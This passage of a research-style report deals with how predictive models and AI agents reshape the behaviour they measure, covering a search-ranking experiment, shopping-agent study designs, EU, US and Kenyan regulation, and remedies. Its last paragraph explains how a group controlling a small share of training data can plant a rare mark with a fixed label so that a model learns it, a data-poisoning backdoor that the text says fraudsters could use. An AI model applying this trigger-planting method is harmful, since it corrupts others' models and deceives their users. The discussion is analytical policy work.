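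Nobody can test every possible change, but a single experiment gives a minimum for *P*, because the largest effect is at least as big as the effect of any one change. This assumes that people don't influence each other. If they do, changing the software for a few users may not show what would happen if the company changed it for everyone.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a minimum for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that worked on Google and Bing. For each search, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped two of the top three, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625, almost all of them on Google.

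Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, a loss of about 44%. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages that had shopping boxes, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down and shown with the boxes and advertisements than when it kept its place and was shown without them. That figure is less certain because such pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

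The experiment also separated the ranking's accuracy from its influence on clicks. In every order tested, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so clicks alone would have supported any of these orders. But Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when placed there. Google's ranking therefore reflected real differences in relevance, and the top position added a large effect of its own.

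Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants personally, so they may not be typical. The experiment also measured only immediate clicks, so it can't show whether people's interests change after years of seeing certain results first. Still, it shows that outsiders can run a proper experiment on a large platform without its permission. The European Commission had tried a similar experiment on Bing for its case against Google over shopping results, but had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

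### Which methods suit general-purpose AI

A lender knows whom it scored, what the score was and whether the person repaid, but a chatbot company has no comparable record of its effects. Most people already use AI or read text that others wrote with it, so few can serve as a holdout group. Users also influence each other, models change every few months, and there is no single outcome to measure like repayment.

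| Method | How it could work for general-purpose AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Run an old model on websites or unassisted writing from different years | Other models are changing the world too |
| Holdout group | Leave out whole schools, offices or websites | Few are free of AI |
| Random assignment | Randomise one narrow output, such as a choice of words or the order of products | Reveals the effect of that output only |
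| CheckerBoard | Probably unsuitable | Needs many deliberate errors |
| Three successive models | Track one quantity, such as how often models and people use a certain word | Each version differs in design, and conditions keep changing |
| Staggered release | Compare countries or firms that got a tool at different times | People can use a competitor's tool while they wait |

The frozen model is the best place to start because nobody has to be kept away from AI. It can't establish the cause, so researchers should combine it with a randomised test of something narrow, like the picture-guessing game in which people picked up a chatbot's words. A chatbot company could run a larger test by giving some of its users a version that avoids a few words the chatbot uses often, then checking what those users write without help.

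Researchers should randomise groups instead of individuals if the effect is likely to spread between people. If half the staff of an office get a new writing assistant, the other half will be exposed to its influence through their colleagues' emails. Giving the assistant to everyone in fifty of a hundred offices keeps most of that influence within the group that has it, but the study then has a hundred units instead of several thousand.

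Outsiders can alter what people see without a company's help, as in the search experiment. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes how a browser extension can read a feed, change it and display the new version. The same technique could reorder or hide parts of a chatbot's reply, at least for people who use it in a browser.

When there is no single natural outcome to measure, researchers also have to choose one before they see the data. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if AI has changed nothing.

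### A plan for agents on shopping sites

Shopping sites would be a good first case, because their pages are public and many shopping tasks have answers that people can check. A study would have to show that the sites changed, that agents caused the change, and that the same agent does better as a result.

Researchers could start with 200 independently run online shops and save a copy of each shop's pages every three months. They would write ten tasks per shop, such as finding a waterproof jacket in a certain size for under $80 including delivery, and have two people agree on the correct answers. The main outcome would be the share of tasks an AI agent completes correctly. For tasks that involve checkout, the agent would use the live site and stop before paying.

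They would then freeze an open-weight model along with its harness and instructions. They would give the same tasks to a second model that no shopping product uses and to new groups of people each time.

To find out whether agents cause shops to change, the researchers would send a randomly chosen half of the owners a report on where agents failed on their site. The other owners would get theirs a year later. This would test only for changes that owners make because of what they know about agents. A company with its own shopping agent could test the effect of deployment more directly by choosing at random which shops the agent visits in its first six months.

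A trial with 200 shops might be large enough if the reports raise agents' average success by ten percentage points. Elnaffar and Rashidi's redesign raised agents' success in their experimental shop by 40 points. If a quarter of the owners who got a report made changes that worked as well, the average gain in their half would be ten points. Tasks within one shop tend to succeed or fail together, so ten tasks might provide only as much information as three or four independent ones. On that assumption, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% probability takes about 100 shops in each half. Detecting a five-point rise would take about 400 in each half.

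Shared software could spoil the comparison. A company that hosts thousands of shops can make them all easier for agents to use in one update, as seems to have happened with the checkout profiles that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues counted. The shops being compared should therefore be independently run. Researchers could study hosted shops separately and treat each update as a single event.

If agents and people both do better on the new pages, the shops have probably become clearer for everyone. If only the agents do better, the pages now suit agents better without helping human customers. If agents complete more purchases but choose worse products, sellers have learned to influence the agents, and those purchases should not count as successes in the main outcome. Restoring old features one at a time on the saved copies would show which changes mattered.

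Testing two models on old and new versions of 200 shops, with ten tasks each, takes 8,000 runs. The human comparison would need another 4,000 attempts and would probably cost more, so the researchers might limit it to 50 of the shops.

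## Who has to look for these effects, and what can be done about them

A trial of this kind could show that shops had changed to suit agents, but not whether anyone should object. Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to a model's influence, both of which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi has criticised. One is to welcome the influence as a way to bring about good outcomes. But forecasters who aim for good outcomes may let their values shape the forecast, and people may then stop believing it. The other is to counteract the influence, which could also remove its benefits, such as the reduction in readmissions that a hospital model helps to achieve.

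It is more useful to ask whether each change leaves the people who adapt better off. This is hard to tell, because a lender's records show who repaid but not how they managed it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a default costs the lender money but also makes the borrower poorer, and that developers usually leave the borrower's loss out of the model. They cite research in which standard fairness rules for lending didn't always help the disadvantaged group in the long run.

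Another test is whether people could have refused. Using it respects the judgement of a borrower who is happy to save regularly in return for a higher limit. But children cannot refuse to learn standard spelling, and few people think that is unjust. Also, someone who needs cash for a hospital bill today may accept almost any terms.

A change can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair if the company benefits while the people it scores do the work. Researchers use the term "social burden" for the time, effort or money that deserving applicants must spend to get a good result.

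Finally, the model's assumptions may have been wrong from the start. Conformity can hide this, because people who adapt to a false assumption make it look true.

These tests can disagree, but the last one matters most when people can't refuse. A lender with a foolish assumption loses customers if borrowers can easily go elsewhere, but otherwise the mistake can last for years at the borrowers' expense.

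### Phone sharing and agent-ready websites

Lenders in Nairobi have good reason to suspect a phone that someone has used for 20 loan applications in ten days. Honest borrowers would benefit if lenders caught more fraud and passed on the savings. But if a lender marks down every applicant who shares a phone, a family that wants better terms has to buy a second handset, and many families share a phone because they can't afford two. The family can try another lender, but it may use the same check.

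The assumption is also doubtful. People who share phones may default more often only because they are poorer, in which case a second handset would improve the score without reducing the risk. A lender could check this by comparing borrowers with similar incomes who do and don't share. It therefore seems fair to limit repeated applications from one handset, but not to penalize sharing itself.

Agent-ready websites do better on most of these tests, at least for now. Owners who ignore agents lose little while few customers use them, but they will lose more if agents become common. Owners pay for a redesign that mostly benefits agents' users, which is reasonable if it also helps human customers, but not if it only tailors product descriptions to one model.

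### What European law requires

Almost no law in force in December 2026 requires a company to check whether its model has changed the people it scores. The closest rule is *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, available online from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It requires developers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which it calls feedback loops.

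The rule covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It does not cover a score that nobody retrains, even if borrowers reorganise their finances around it. The word "biased" is also open to interpretation. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model's predictions match the survival records, so a hospital could say that the model's outputs are not biased.

McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that credit scoring counts as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. A European lender that checked for shared handsets might therefore argue that the check was exempt as fraud detection.

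None of these requirements applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The scores that have had the longest time to change people's behaviour may therefore be exempt.

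The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The postponement doesn't mention this duty, but it covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so in practice developers have little they must monitor yet.

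The larger problem is that the duty concerns the system, not the people it affects. If a credit score became more accurate because borrowers had changed their habits, its monitoring report would show only the improvement. The Commission could partly fix this without a new law. It has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could use the template to ask developers to test an unchanged copy of the model on old and new data.

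The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, comes closer to covering slow social change. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess each year whether their design or algorithms create "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and people's mental well-being. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. These rules could cover a recommender that gradually made political views more uniform, but probably not a chatbot that made everyone's prose sound alike, because that effect doesn't clearly fit any of the listed risks.

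On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law. It must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It is unclear how far duties written for search engines apply to conversations in which the chatbot doesn't search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the decision raises to be settled only as the Commission supervises OpenAI.

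### Whether the rules for general-purpose AI cover slow change

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these already apply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to "society as a whole". Under the accompanying code of practice, developers must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear). They must also look for others. A developer could study whether its chatbot was narrowing its users' opinions, but no rule clearly requires it to.

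Duties to report incidents are poorly suited to gradual effects. For high-risk systems, the incidents listed in the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory credit scoring might count as a breach of rights, but a steady change in how people save or write would not.

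American state laws are narrower still. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A change spread over years and millions of conversations would not meet this definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets severe harms and safety incidents.

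The legislators' choice is defensible, because a deadline of a few days makes sense for a stolen model or a cyberattack, while nobody could report a change in the language within 72 hours. However, these laws leave no one responsible for looking for gradual effects.

### Kenya's rules and Safaricom's influence

Kenyan law regulates lenders more closely than credit scores. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer, except where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has consented. A loan app can probably use one of these exceptions. The lender must still tell the person about the automated decision, and the person can ask the lender to reconsider.

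A Kenyan law passed in December 2021 required digital lenders that take no deposits to get a licence from the central bank. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* (Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, 2025) reports that the bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants by March 2024, and that the rest could go on lending while they waited. Parliament widened the licensing rules in late 2024 to cover other lenders that take no deposits. But the 2021 law added no new controls on banks, whose loans through Safaricom made up over 80% of the market.

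A law about digital credit left out most digital credit. Upadhyaya and colleagues interviewed 31 people and found no sign that Safaricom or its partner banks had lobbied for this exclusion. Safaricom made a few suggestions, which Parliament didn't adopt. The smaller lenders did lobby. Their association paid for a study by the consultancy PwC, and Parliament dropped a requirement for them to hold a minimum amount of capital.

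The researchers attribute this to "structural power", the influence a company has without asking for anything, because the government depends on it. Safaricom pays roughly a tenth of all Kenyan corporate tax, and banks paid between 24% and 36% of it from 2019 to 2022. The state also makes welfare payments through M-Pesa and used it for the Hustler Fund. Meanwhile, officials and newspapers blamed "rogue lenders", often foreign ones, for the industry's problems.

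Structural power is difficult to prove, because a company's silence looks the same whether or not it has influence. The central bank already supervised banks and may have thought they needed no new rules. Regulators have also acted against Safaricom before. They made it connect M-Pesa to rival networks, although it resisted and the change took until 2018. Upadhyaya and colleagues could not interview either Safaricom or the central bank.

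Their best evidence is that Parliament had the facts. While it was debating the bill, Kenya's Competition Authority published a report stating that a few regulated banks made the vast majority of digital loans. Parliament also left out the report's recommendation to monitor the market using lenders' administrative data, which might have helped to show how borrowers were changing.

Later reforms relied mostly on persuasion. Since November 2022, every credit report has had to state that a lender should not refuse a loan because of the score alone. This could reduce the pressure to conform to the score, but Upadhyaya and colleagues note that it depends on lenders' goodwill.

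### Measuring a company's power to steer people

Competition authorities usually judge a company's power by its prices and market share, measures that are hard to apply to a free service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose using performative power instead.

They illustrate this with the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in search results. Suppose 80% of a rival's visitors from search come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the rival is in one of the top two places. The browser experiment on search results found that Google could take away up to 66% of clicks from the first place. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reduce this by a fifth to allow for the second place. Google could then divert

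0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the rival's traffic.

They call this a conservative minimum, but the 66% applies only to pages with shopping boxes. The experiment's 44% loss for simply moving down one place gives an estimate of about 20%. That is still a lot of customers to lose because of a competitor's decision. The estimate doesn't show that Google did anything wrong, and a court would still have to decide how much power is too much.

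A similar test might work in Kenya. The three biggest digital loan products appear on M-Pesa's own menu, so the Competition Authority could measure how many borrowers would choose another lender if it appeared there too.

The measure can miss effects that companies produce together, though. In the simplest theory, two companies with identical services have no performative power, because anyone who dislikes one can switch to the other. But if both use models that reward the same behaviour, switching doesn't help. Suppose a hundred employers each screen applications with a model that favours the same style of cover letter. Together they can change how everyone applies for jobs, but an authority that investigated them one at a time would miss this because none of them has much power alone.

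### Remedies and who could require them

The cheapest remedy is for developers to save a baseline before release, consisting of a copy of the model, a set of test cases and a record of how people behaved at the time. Nobody can create this record later, and most ways of measuring conformity are much weaker without it. The Commission could include the baseline in its monitoring template. For general-purpose systems built on a company's own model, the EU's AI Office can already order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check that it complies with the Act. However, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before release, so a duty to keep a baseline would have to take effect when the product goes on sale. The strongest objection is privacy, because the company would have to keep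 people's records for years, but it could reduce the risk by removing names and storing only a sample. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, since a regulator can inspect a saved model without publishing it.

A holdout group provides better evidence of causation but has greater drawbacks. A financial or medical regulator could require one as a condition of approval. Fybish and Susnjak raise the ethical problem that some patients would go without a treatment the model recommends, just so the hospital can collect data. This objection is strong if the model is known to help. If nobody knows whether it helps, using it for everyone is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. Hospitals could limit the holdout to borderline cases and stop early if one group did clearly worse.

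Holdout groups would burden small companies more than large ones. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76%, a bank with a million borrowers needs a holdout group of about 900, fewer than one in a thousand. A lender with 5,000 borrowers needs about 1,100, more than a fifth of its customers. A regulator could exempt small lenders or let several that use the same scoring software share one test.

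Outside researchers can look for effects that a company would rather not find. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A platform can ask for a request to be changed on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets, and outsiders can't easily check this claim because only the platform knows what data it holds. Letting researchers analyse data in secure rooms, without taking it away, would address much of the concern about trade secrets. The law doesn't cover lenders or employers, so a national regulator would have to create similar access to their records.

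Governments can also ban particular features, and so can companies that control access to a market. In 2023, Google stopped loan apps on its Android store from reading users' contacts, which removed a source of data and a means of shaming debtors in front of their friends. A ban on using shared handsets as a sign of risk would directly remove the pressure on families. Lenders could object that they would miss real fraud or have to charge everyone more. They could also switch to other features that reveal nearly the same thing, such as the number of people named in a phone's payment messages. A regulator would therefore have to check the scores families receive as well as the list of features.

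Lenders can adopt manipulation-resistant scores without waiting for a regulator, but these scores mainly protect the lender. Suppose a loan requires ten deposits a month and anyone can fake three more, so the lender raises the requirement to 13. An honest trader who makes 11 deposits now has to add two, although her business is as sound as before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under the usual assumption that everyone responds in a perfectly calculating way, the rules that are best for the institution impose the greatest social burden. A regulator that encouraged these methods should ask how much they burden honest applicants as well as how much they improve accuracy. Small lenders would also struggle to pay for an experiment like the one in Nairobi to find out which behaviours are easy to fake.

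Open standards for agents would spare website owners from adapting to each company's product separately. Standards bodies could write them, and a competition authority could require a dominant company to follow them. Kenya's mobile money networks show why connecting rival systems helps and how long it can take. Before the networks were connected, customers of other networks paid up to two and a half times as much to withdraw money sent from Safaricom's M-Pesa. Regulators discussed connecting them in 2011 and made it compulsory in 2014, but transfers between people on different networks began only in 2018. The main objection to a standard for agents is that it makes adapting to them easier and so encourages more of it, and a poor standard would lead every site to adapt to the same mistake.

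A right to contest a score helps people whom a model has misjudged, such as someone who buys a recycled phone number and has a stranger's debts counted against them. European data-protection law lets people challenge important automated decisions, and Kenyan law lets them ask for reconsideration. Lenders object that explaining a score reveals trade secrets and helps people to game it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Gaming is a real danger, but a lender can correct an error such as a wrong phone number without publishing its formula.

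But this right does little to reveal conformity. A family that has already bought a second phone gets a good score and has nothing to contest. Complaints come from people who don't fit the model, so they may become rarer as more people adapt to it.

People can also act together to influence a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe groups that put a shared signal in the data a company learns from, and cite research on using such methods to get lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services. Suppose a group controls 1% of the training data, adds a mark to its items that would otherwise appear in one item in 10,000, and gives them all the same label. If the company's model fits the data perfectly, it will give that label to new items with the mark at least 99% of the time. Nobody outside the group has to approve the plan or know about it, so fraudsters can use the method as easily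 as a union of delivery drivers can.
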